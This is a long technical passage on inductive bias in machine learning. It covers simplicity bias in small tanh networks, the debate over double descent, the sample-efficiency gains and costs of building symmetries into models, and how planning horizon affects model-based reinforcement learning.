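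The researchers used a network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units each. Every unit applies the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, to its total input. This network can represent all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) Boolean functions of seven inputs, meaning functions that take and return only 0 or 1. Before training, the researchers drew the weights at random from a bell curve with a width of either 1 or 8. At a width of 1, the network gives similar inputs similar outputs. At larger widths, tanh networks enter a regime physicists call chaotic, in which the layers scramble the inputs until the outputs for different inputs are nearly unrelated. As the network's depth and the bell curve's width go to infinity, every function becomes equally likely and the bias vanishes.

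To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, in numerical order of input, and applied Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's 1976 compression method. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word where the text stops being a copy of something earlier. The researchers defined Lempel–Ziv complexity as the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For example, 0101… splits into three words (0, 1 and a copy of what came before), so its complexity is 21. The two constant strings get 7 by definition, and the highest value in 100 million random strings was 179. The score is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and it exaggerates the complexity of the most complex strings. The researchers got the same qualitative results with two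 other measures.

The main experiment had these steps:

1. Choose a target function of a given complexity.
2. Pick 64 of the 128 inputs at random as training data.
3. Draw random starting weights and train the network until it gets all 64 right.
4. Count its errors on the other 64 inputs.
5. Repeat 1,000 times, then move to a target of another complexity.

For comparison, the researchers added an unbiased learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. It does no better than chance on any target, which follows from the counting argument for no free lunch.

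On simple targets, the network with width 1 made far fewer errors than the network with width 8. Individual runs showed that this was because the width-8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the function that the width-1 network learned most often was usually simpler than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets.

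### Capping the complexity

In a second experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function whose complexity exceeded a cap. They used 100 training inputs this time, which leaves 28 unseen inputs and 2²⁸ (about 270 million) functions that fit the training data. They could check all of these functions and so work out the unbiased learner's error without sampling. They also trained 5,000 networks and discarded those that had learned a function above the cap.

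When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error rose roughly linearly with the cap, as the finite-class guarantee predicts. The error of the network with width 1 barely changed, because that network seldom learned complex functions even when the cap allowed them. The network with width 8 lacked this tendency, and its errors could be as large as the unbiased learner's.

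A cap set below the target's complexity is too strong a bias, and one set above it is too weak, so the cap tests both cases. The comparison between the two networks tests only a bias that is too weak, because Mingard and colleagues could not make the networks' simplicity bias much stronger than it already was. They also tried widths below 1, and the networks' errors hardly changed.

### Why one bias was strong enough

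The network with width 8 also has a simplicity bias. The researchers estimated that random weights produce each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. But an average function has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest functions would each turn up about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws. Each complex function is less likely, but there are so many of them that almost every draw gives one.

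Suppose the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ and each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the simplicity bias. The total probability at complexity K is then proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α = 1, every complexity has the same total probability. If α = 0.9, functions of complexity 130 are together 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as functions of complexity 30, although each is 2⁹⁰ times less probable than a function of complexity 30. If α = 1.1, the functions of complexity 30 are together 1,024 times as probable, and a learner needs more data to learn a complex target function.

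The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for each network and recorded the resulting functions. For width 1, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat, so α was close to 1. For width 8, it rose steeply toward complex functions. This difference explains the errors, because the first network has the kind of prior that raised the error by only four points in the calculation above, while the second is much closer to an unbiased learner.

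Training data then act on this prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs survives about once in 850 times. Bayes' rule multiplies that chance by the prior. (The total prior probability of all the functions that fit is called the marginal likelihood, and it measures how well a network's bias matches the data.)

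Mingard and colleagues used this rule to predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be, without any information about the training algorithm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, averaged about 0.27 between their predictions and the measured results, compared with 2.26 between the two networks. Statistical tests could still distinguish most of the predictions from the measurements. So the prior accounts for most of the difference between the networks, but not for every effect of training.

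### What the small networks leave out

Both networks failed on complex targets because a bias toward simplicity can't help with them. A learner that has seen half of a complex function's outputs knows almost nothing about the rest unless it has some reason to expect that particular function. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a network that beats chance on simple targets must do slightly worse than chance on others. Because most functions are complex, a tiny loss on each complex target is enough to offset the gain on the simple ones.

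A network's bias also differs from Lempel–Ziv simplicity. The *Supplementary Information* includes tests on functions of five inputs, each written as a string of 32 outputs. Repeating 0011 gives the function that copies the fourth input, and repeating 1001 gives the function that checks whether the last two inputs are equal. Both strings have the same Lempel–Ziv complexity, but 100 million random draws of the weights never produced the second function. The network with width 1 learned the second function less well than the first from 16 examples. It did worse than guessing on parity, the function that checks whether the number of ones is even. With seven inputs and 100 examples, it learned both kinds of function well. A bias can therefore have the right overall strength but be the wrong kind for a particular simple target, although more data made up for this here.

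The network also has only seven inputs. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one of three referees rejected the paper twice, partly because "nobody uses such structure empirically". The researchers replied that small models are useful, as simplified models of magnets are in physics, and that the network could easily overfit, which was the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also compared their results with a calculation that stands in for an infinitely wide network and found similar distributions. The other two referees recommended publication, one after revisions.

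The paper also reports tests on images of handwritten digits (1,000 training images) and small colour photographs (5,000). On both, a wider spread of starting weights and more layers each raised the error of tanh networks. When the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank, as it did in the small system. These networks are too large for anyone to compute the likelihoods directly, so the explanation rests on the resemblance between these results and those from the small system.

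### Do very large networks refute the trade-off?

Many successful networks have more parameters than training examples. They can fit even random labels, so guarantees based on the size of the class, including those that use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, give no useful limit on their error. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named a related pattern double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error falls and then rises, as the trade-off predicts. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

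Double descent does not contradict the trade-off, because the number of parameters is closer to a measure of the size of the class than of the weakness of the bias. For example, the network with width 1 could represent all 2¹²⁸ functions, yet a cap on complexity hardly improved it. Wilson argues that adding parameters can even strengthen the bias, and that this explains the second descent.

For example, suppose the true output is the average of two input features. A learner sees the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), whose true outputs are 1 and 1.005, but a measurement error turns the second output into 1.1. A linear model with two weights can fit both measurements only with the weights −9 and 10. At a new input (1, 2), it predicts 11, while the true answer is 1.5. This is the interpolation threshold, where the model must fit the error and only one set of weights does so.

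If we now add a third, irrelevant feature that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of three weights fit the data. A learner that takes the set with the smallest sum of squares, as simple training methods for linear models do when they start from zero, gets weights of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.095. The third weight absorbs the measurement error, and if the third feature is 0 at the new input, the model predicts 1.50. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the larger one predicts better because many sets of weights fit the data and the learner's rule favours small ones.

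In Wilson's account, the same thing happens in neural networks. Up to the threshold, extra parameters mostly help the model fit the data. Past it, every candidate fits, and more parameters enlarge the share of solutions that are flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Flat solutions tend to be more compressible. As evidence, Wilson cites a 2020 study in which larger networks ended training with fewer effective parameters, measured by counting the directions in weight space that the data determine. In another study, drawing weights at random until a network fit the data gave results competitive with ordinary training. This suggests the preference comes largely from how many good solutions there are, which agrees with Mingard and colleagues' successful prediction from random weights.

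Wilson also applies the prior-weighted guarantee to large networks, in a version that allows training errors. Compressed size replaces the description length, as in the bound for networks trained on tables. One study used this approach to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs. More recent guarantees get tighter as networks grow.

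Wilson therefore calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer, since a flexible model with a good preference can have both low approximation error and low estimation error. That is right about the size of the class, but a trade-off remains in the strength of the preference, as the calculation with α shows, and a preference that suits simple targets does not help with complex ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about double descent in linear regression. The peak comes mainly from variance, the sensitivity of the fitted model to which examples it saw, and a favourable rule for choosing among perfect fits brings the variance down again. With an extreme number of parameters, though, the error approaches that of a model that has learned nothing, because the preference for small weights shrinks the useful ones too.

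### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about whether double descent is a real effect of complexity or a result of how people measure complexity. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that it is an artefact, because the curve disappears under another measure of complexity. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) uses tree-based models on genomic data to explore a related idea, that the second descent appears only when a graph plots several kinds of complexity on one axis.

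Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure Curth's group used is implicitly defined through test error and so could never show a second descent. Their own measure compares the features a model computes for different inputs. Complexity is 0 when the features all point in the same direction, because the model must then treat the inputs alike, and 1 when they are at right angles, because each prediction can then vary freely.

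When they repeated Belkin's experiments with this measure, the second descent remained for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for linear models with fixed random features. It disappeared for neural networks and for gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another. In both, models with more parameters eventually became less complex. In the original experiment on handwritten digits, the second descent began exactly where Belkin's group had changed how they set the starting weights, so this change may account for part of the curve.

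This supports Wilson's claim that bigger networks can be simpler in effect. But a network's features change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the whole training run. A designer can't determine the measure from the architecture before training, and it doesn't explain why training leads to simpler solutions.

Double descent may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the second descent is not expected when designers stop training early, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. The trade-off in the strength of the bias does not depend on double descent, since the trade-off appeared in the capped learner, whose parameter count never changed.

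Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks prefer more compressible solutions. How much the training algorithm adds is also unsettled. Wilson thinks the algorithm's biases can improve predictions but are not necessary for good ones, whereas Mingard and colleagues leave room for a larger role. They distinguish why large networks predict well at all, which their prior addresses, from what makes one good network better than another. They expect that learning new features during training matters for the second question, and that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases of that sort, beyond the simplicity bias that random weights already have.

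## What a correct symmetry saves and a wrong one costs

Designers often know a symmetry of a task, meaning a transformation of the input that leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a predictable way. For instance, a cat in an image is still a cat after it moves three pixels to the right. A learner with the right symmetry built in can need far fewer examples, but the wrong symmetry can cause errors that no amount of data removes.

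### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose one program names the animal in a photograph and another marks the pixels that belong to it. If a cat in the photograph moves three pixels to the right, the first program should still output "cat", and the region marked by the second should move three pixels to the right. The first program should therefore be invariant to shifts and the second equivariant to them. In symbols, a function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g, and equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). The transformations must form a group, a set that includes the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. Rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, for example, form a group.

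A convolutional layer gets its equivariance by applying the same small filter at every position. For example, if six pixels are joined in a ring, with the last pixel next to the first, and the filter subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour, then the input (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0) gives the output (0, 0, 5, −5, 0, 0). Shifting the input one place to the right shifts the output by the same amount, to (0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0). The squares of the outputs add up to 50 in both cases, so a network that ends with such a sum is invariant to the shift.

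A fully connected layer with six inputs and six outputs has 36 weights. If the layer must be equivariant to shifts, each weight can depend only on the offset between its input and output, which leaves six free weights. The filter above uses two of the six because it also assumes that only neighbours matter.

### Why fully connected networks need more examples

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function a convolutional one can, so the difference in how much data they need cannot come from what they can represent. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, traced it to training. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. If we rotate all the training and test inputs in this space the same way, a fully connected network with starting weights drawn from a bell curve and trained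 by ordinary gradient descent makes the same predictions. (Such a rotation mixes pixel values together, which is different from turning the picture.) The network therefore learns a task and every rotated version of it equally well.

A small example shows how a wrong symmetry increases error. Each input has d pixels, one of which is +1 or −1 while the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero pixel. Because rotating the inputs makes no difference to the network, its prediction for a new input depends only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero pixel where every training input had a 0. Their inner products are all zero whichever sign the pixel has, so the network predicts the same label for both signs and is wrong on half of these inputs, for an overall error of at least a quarter.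 A shift-invariant learner needs only one example of each sign.

The main theorem concerns inputs of 2d numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve. The label records whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the rest. Any training method unaffected by rotations needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. A two-layer convolutional network reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after on the order of (1/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples, regardless of d. The d² arises because a rotation of d axes has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable angles (499,500 for d = 1,000). The number of clearly different rotated tasks grows exponentially with the number of angles, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit for telling them apart.

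This theorem does not cover the popular optimiser Adam, because rotations affect it. Reordering the pixels does not affect it, though, and Li and colleagues used another task for such methods. Two pixels in a ring of d are lit, and the learner must classify them as adjacent or separated by one dark pixel. A method unaffected by pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter. For 1,000 pixels that is at least 100 examples, whereas seven are enough for a convolutional network to learn the task perfectly with 95% probability.

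A tiny convolutional network can express these tasks, so the savings on ordinary photographs may be much smaller. The tasks do show that a fully connected network is not a neutral baseline, because its training has a symmetry that the task lacks, which gives it the wrong bias.

### The gain for smooth functions

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving for a whole family of tasks. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from the training outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, with a penalty on rough functions. If the true function is exactly invariant and the measure of similarity has the same invariance, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is proportional to

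(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples. The number of derivatives the true function has, s, measures its smoothness and must exceed d/2. V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after we merge all inputs that the symmetry maps to one another. No other method has a better worst-case rate.

A finite group of |G| transformations divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 shifts if pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other, so each image counts as 784 examples. If the input is a set of ten items whose order doesn't matter, each example counts as 10!, or about 3.6 million.

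A continuous symmetry group also lowers the dimension. It takes 12 numbers to give the positions of four atoms. If the answer does not change when we move or turn the whole molecule, only six dimensions remain. For s = 8, cutting the error tenfold takes about 56 times as much data in 12 dimensions and about 24 times as much in six.

The formula describes how error falls as the amount of data grows. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which covers a narrower class of kernels and groups, the gain approaches |G| only as the number of examples n grows. The gain is smaller with few examples because the learner can then fit only very smooth functions, and a larger share of those already have the symmetry.

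Exact invariance can also require a lot of computation. One way to get it is to average a model's output over every transformation, which is impractical for the 3.6 million orderings of ten items. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, a suitable average over a number of transformations proportional to log|G|/ε gives the same error as the full average up to a constant factor, where |G| is the total number of transformations and ε is the target error. For ten items, the natural logarithm of |G| is only about 15.

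### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

All these gains assume that the task has the symmetry. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguished three ways in which a model's symmetry can relate to its task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, then applied the distinction to each pair of an input and a transformation, since one task can contain all three. For a model that is invariant to half-turns and must recognise digits:

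- The symmetry is correct for a 0, because a 0 turned upside down is another 0 that could appear in the data.
- It is incorrect for a 6, because the turned digit also appears in the data but is a 9.
- It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 never appears in the data, so there is no right answer for it to contradict.

An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error, which we can calculate before training. An orbit is a set of inputs that the symmetry's transformations turn into one another.

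1. An invariant model gives every input in an orbit the same label.
2. Whichever label it gives, it is wrong on every input in the orbit with a different true label. Its best choice is the most probable label, and the probability of the remaining inputs is the smallest error it can make on that orbit.
3. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so the smallest total error is the sum over the orbits.

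The error is at least Σ_O [P(O) − max_y P(O, y)], where P(O) is the probability that an input lies in orbit O and P(O, y) is the probability that it lies in O and has label y.

Suppose a half-turn makes every 6 look exactly like a 9, and each digit makes up 10% of the data. A model that is invariant to half-turns must give the same answer for a 6 and the 9 it turns into. The two are equally probable, so the model is wrong on at least 10% of all cases, whether it always predicts 6, always predicts 9 or varies its answer from pair to pair. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s 5%, with the same ratio in every pair, the minimum would be 5%. More training data cannot lower this minimum, so it is pure approximation error.

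For numerical outputs, an invariant model minimizes squared error by predicting the average true answer over each orbit, so the lowest error it can reach is the variance of the true answer within orbits.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested the calculation on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections. It got 92.5% right, above the predicted maximum of 90% but below the 96.6% of an ordinary convolutional network. The invariant network scored 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, and on the other eight digits it was about as accurate as the ordinary network or better. The researchers suspect that it beat the predicted maximum because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, where 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, accuracy fell most on 2s, from 98.6% with the ordinary network to 91.8% with the invariant one, because a 2 flipped top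 to bottom resembles a 5.

### Symmetries that the data never show

When a symmetry is extrinsic, the minimum error from the formula is zero, but the symmetry can still affect what a network learns. In a 2022 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave networks pairs of images of three coloured ducks. The ducks in the second image had turned by a multiple of 45 degrees, and the network had to identify which of the eight possible turns it was. When the camera is directly above, turning the ducks has the same effect as turning the image, but when the camera is tilted, turning the image produces a view that the camera could never record.

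The researchers distorted the images in several ways that made the symmetry extrinsic. Each time, the rotation-equivariant network outperformed an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, most clearly when data were scarce, though an ordinary network trained on rotated copies of the images did nearly as well. In another version, they made the symmetry incorrect by changing the label from a turn of g to a turn of −g whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. The ordinary network did better on this version. The change doesn't affect the labels for no turn and a half-turn, but the equivariant network can get each of the other six right only half the time, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

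Simulated robots gave similar results. With a camera at an oblique angle, a robot arm with a rotation- and reflection-equivariant policy learned to pick up, push and pull blocks better than the alternatives. Its advantage shrank as the camera tilted closer to the horizontal, especially between 30 and 15 degrees above it. The symmetry became incorrect when the researchers reflected the camera image at random at every step. The equivariant policy then learned almost nothing, while an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

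The 2023 paper gives cases in which an extrinsic symmetry does harm. Suppose the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have one label and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have the other. The sign of the third coordinate separates the labels. A linear model that is invariant to flipping that sign has to ignore the third coordinate. No straight line separates the labels using the other two, so the model gets at most three of the four points right, even though none of the flipped points appears in the data. In a robot experiment, an arm had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace differed in their shades of grey, and a policy equivariant to left-right reflection could tell the sides apart only by learning those shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

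Whether a symmetry helps or harms seems to depend on which information it hides. Turning an image of ducks is close to a true symmetry, one that leaves the answer unchanged. In the sorting task, the symmetry hides the difference between left and right, which is what the robot most needs to know. Wang and colleagues leave to future work a general rule for predicting whether a symmetry will help or harm.

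An unneeded symmetry may also reduce accuracy very little. Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, projected handwritten digits onto a sphere and trained networks to mark the pixels that belonged to a digit. When the test digits were randomly rotated, a rotation-equivariant network with 204,000 parameters beat ordinary convolutional networks with up to 5.5 million, even though the ordinary networks had trained on many rotated copies. When neither the training nor the test digits were rotated, an ordinary network of about the same size matched the equivariant one, and the much larger ones did slightly better. The equivariant network was also slower, taking 111 milliseconds per image compared with six for an ordinary network of similar size.

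### Confidence

A wrong symmetry can also make a model's confidence misleading. A well-calibrated model is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) extended the orbit argument to this error and proved upper and lower bounds on it.

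For yes-or-no tasks, the paper's upper bound on calibration error falls as the symmetry gets worse, but this doesn't mean that a wrong symmetry improves calibration. The bound falls because the worst possible case is a model that is always right but has no confidence in its answers, which a model that must make errors can't be. The lower bound is weak, only about 0.001 in the paper's example of a small network. A model with a wrong symmetry can still be well calibrated. The digit model, for example, could give each 6 and 9 a confidence of 50% and be right half the time.

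In practice, training may not find that solution. Berman and colleagues built a dataset of points on spirals at two heights and trained a height-invariant network on it. When the labels at the two heights mostly disagreed, the network's accuracy was below about 70% and its calibration error reached 25%. They designed the dataset to show that this harm is possible, not that it is typical. On photographs of galaxies, whose type does not depend on their orientation, building in symmetry under more rotations raised accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration.

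### Symmetries that nearly hold

Most real symmetries are only approximate. A person's left and right sides move similarly but not identically, and some neighbourhoods in a road network resemble each other without matching exactly. *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (Huang, Levie and Villar, 2023) derives a formula for when such a symmetry is worth assuming.

In their setting, a learner fits a linear map from N inputs to N outputs by least squares, and then averages the map over a chosen group of reorderings. Averaging reduces the expected squared error by

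σ²(N² − D)/(n − N − 1) − τ²B,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² the variance of the inputs, n the number of examples and D the number of free weights in a map that has the symmetry. B is the size of the part of the true map that breaks the symmetry, measured as a sum of squares. The formula holds for independent bell-curve inputs and n greater than N + 1. The left-hand term is the saving in estimation error, which shrinks as n grows, and the right-hand term is the approximation error, which doesn't.

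We can apply this to the ring of six pixels. A map that is equivariant to shifts has D = 6. One that is equivariant to every reordering of the pixels has D = 2, a weight for the pixel itself and a weight that all the others share. Suppose both variances are 1, and the true map breaks shift symmetry by B = 0.5 and full reordering symmetry by B = 3 (invented values). The reduction in error compared with assuming no symmetry is then:

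| Examples | Shifts only | All reorderings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| 107 | −0.2 | −2.7 |

With eight examples, the cruder assumption is best even though it is six times as wrong. From nine to 66 examples the learner should assume shift symmetry, and beyond 67 it should assume neither. A designer can also choose an intermediate assumption, such as symmetry only under shifts by two places, which leaves 12 free weights. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) studies this choice for signals on a ring, given the number of examples and the size of the defect. A designer can also make the learner prefer symmetry without requiring it.

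Huang and colleagues also compared symmetry groups on filling in missing parts of images, predicting traffic and estimating human poses. The best group was larger than the group of exact symmetries of the underlying network of pixels, roads or joints, but smaller than the group of all reorderings.

Their formula assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If the training data cover only part of the range, adding more data may not make up for a missing symmetry. In an experiment in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), the training examples came from a narrow wedge of orientations and the test examples from all orientations. As the training set grew from 32 to 512 examples, the error of a rotation-equivariant model fell from 0.80 to 0.44, while the error of an unconstrained model with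 seven times as many parameters rose from 1.70 to 2.25. The number of training updates was the same at every size.

Even in this setting, the symmetry has to be nearly right. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a similar test with a simulated particle in a bowl. When the bowl was perfectly round, the equivariant model's error outside the training wedge was 68 to 320 times lower than an ordinary model's. Stretching the bowl in one direction raised the equivariant model's error smoothly. The ordinary model did better once the measured defect in the symmetry passed a threshold between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random seed.

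## How far ahead an agent should plan and how rich its policy should be

The models of a particle in a bowl only predicted what would happen next. An agent can also search a learned model for the policy with the highest return, and this search can turn small prediction errors into bad decisions. The harm depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how many policies it can choose from. Limits on both are inductive biases, and researchers have measured how strict they should be in environments with as few as ten states.

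### How a planner exploits a model's errors

Suppose an agent can work, which earns 0.5 at every step, or enter a cave. Entering earns nothing, but every later step in the cave earns 1. After each of those steps, the agent has a 20% chance of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.99, working forever returns 50 and entering the cave returns 4.8 on average.

The agent does not know the risk, so it estimates it from five observed steps in the cave. With probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three, none of the five ends in a fall. A model based on those counts then contains no pit, and in that model entering the cave returns 99. The agent therefore enters, which is worth about 45 less than working.

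Overestimating the risk does no harm here, because the agent still chooses to work, which is the best policy. A planner picks whichever policy has the highest return in the model, so it tends to pick policies whose returns the model overstates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

A shorter planning horizon protects the agent when its model is missing the pit. In that model, the cave returns γ/(1 − γ) and working returns 0.5/(1 − γ), so an agent that plans with γ below 0.5 keeps working and collects 50. If the cave really had no pit, the same agent would still collect 50 when it could have had 99. The agent no longer needs this protection once it has more data. After 50 observed steps, the chance of having seen no fall is about one in 70,000, and a single fall in 50 steps is enough to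 keep an agent that plans with γ = 0.99 out of the cave.

### Why a short horizon leaves fewer policies

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this effect with learning theory. In their analysis, the task fixes an evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, which defines the return used to judge the agent, and the agent chooses a planning discount factor, γ, which can be lower. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, then follows the policy that is optimal in this model under γ. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

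If the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, its hypothesis class Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the class contains one policy, apart from ties.

Raising γ adds policies to the class and removes none. If a policy is optimal for γ = 0.5 in some environment, it is also optimal for γ = 0.9 in a slowed version of that environment, where at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9. This is because a planner with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies in the slowed version exactly as a planner with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original.

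With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| policies that always take the same action in the same state. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for fixed rewards and γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) of these policies are optimal under some transition probabilities, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state. For almost any policy, we can invent an environment in which its actions lead to the state with the highest reward and all other actions lead to a state with a lower reward. With ten states and two actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from one to between 256 and 1,024 as γ rises from 0 toward 1.

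### The bound

The agent's loss is the return it gives up by following its own policy instead of the best one, from the starting state where the difference is largest. If R_max is the largest reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / 2n).

The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon, which corresponds to approximation error. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which corresponds to estimation error. The first term equals R_max times the difference between 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), the most return that planning with γ instead of γ_eval could leave out. For γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it is 100 − 10 = 90, out of a maximum return of 100.

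The model-error cost comes from four steps:

1. Take one policy, one state and one action. The model's estimate of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is an average over n samples, each between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). A standard inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its true value.
2. The limit has to hold for every state, every action and every policy in Π_γ at once, so the logarithm contains the product |S||A||Π_γ|.
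3. One-step errors accumulate along the horizon, which multiplies them by up to 1/(1 − γ). Together with the range of values in step 1, this gives the square in the denominator.
4. The model may overrate the policy that the planner picks and also underrate the best one, which accounts for the factor of 2.

For ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, with all 1,024 policies in the class, the bound works out as follows:

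| Planning discount factor | Horizon cost | Bound with 1,000 samples | Bound with 100,000 samples | Bound with 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 107 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 165 | 16.5 |

The discount factor with the lowest bound rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99 as data accumulate. But the bound is very loose, because its horizon term covers the worst case for every reward beyond the horizon. With γ = 0.9 the bound never falls below 90, however much data the agent has, and no policy can lose more than 100 anyway.

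Using a smaller count of policies in the bound doesn't help much. Arumugam and colleagues generated random environments and counted the policies that were optimal. The count grew gradually with γ, and they approximated it as 11e^γ − 10, which is 1 at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. Even with that count, the bound is lowest at the true discount factor only when the agent has more than about 900,000 samples of each action in each state.

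### What happens in random environments

The effect also appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For each environment, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions). They learned a model from each dataset, planned in it with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured the loss in the real environment using a discount factor of 0.99.

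In a typical environment, the loss fell and then rose as the planning discount factor γ increased. The best γ was positively correlated with the number of trajectories in almost all of the 1,000 environments, but on average it stayed far below 0.99 even with 50 trajectories. A plot of return against γ resembles the usual picture of overfitting, because the return in the learned model keeps rising while the return in the real environment peaks and then falls.

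Fifty trajectories give about 25 samples of each action in each state. With so few samples, the bound on the loss is lowest at γ = 0, where it is nearly 100. The measured losses in the typical environment were no more than about 5. One reason for the difference is that each action sends the agent at random to one of half the states, so a poor choice does little lasting damage and an agent that ignores the distant future loses little. A short horizon would lead to a much larger loss in a maze with a single distant reward.

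Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when the planner had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. The planner used tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state, and a limited sample of futures acts like an inaccurate model. On a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, the best search depth was less than 20 steps, although episodes last hundreds of steps. The best depth increased as the number of simulated futures went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

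### Noisy policies and small networks

The discount factor is only one way to narrow the search. Arumugam and colleagues proved a version of the bound for any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best one in the set, plus twice the model's largest error in estimating the return of any policy in the set. Adding policies to the set never widens the gap, but it never lowers the largest error either.

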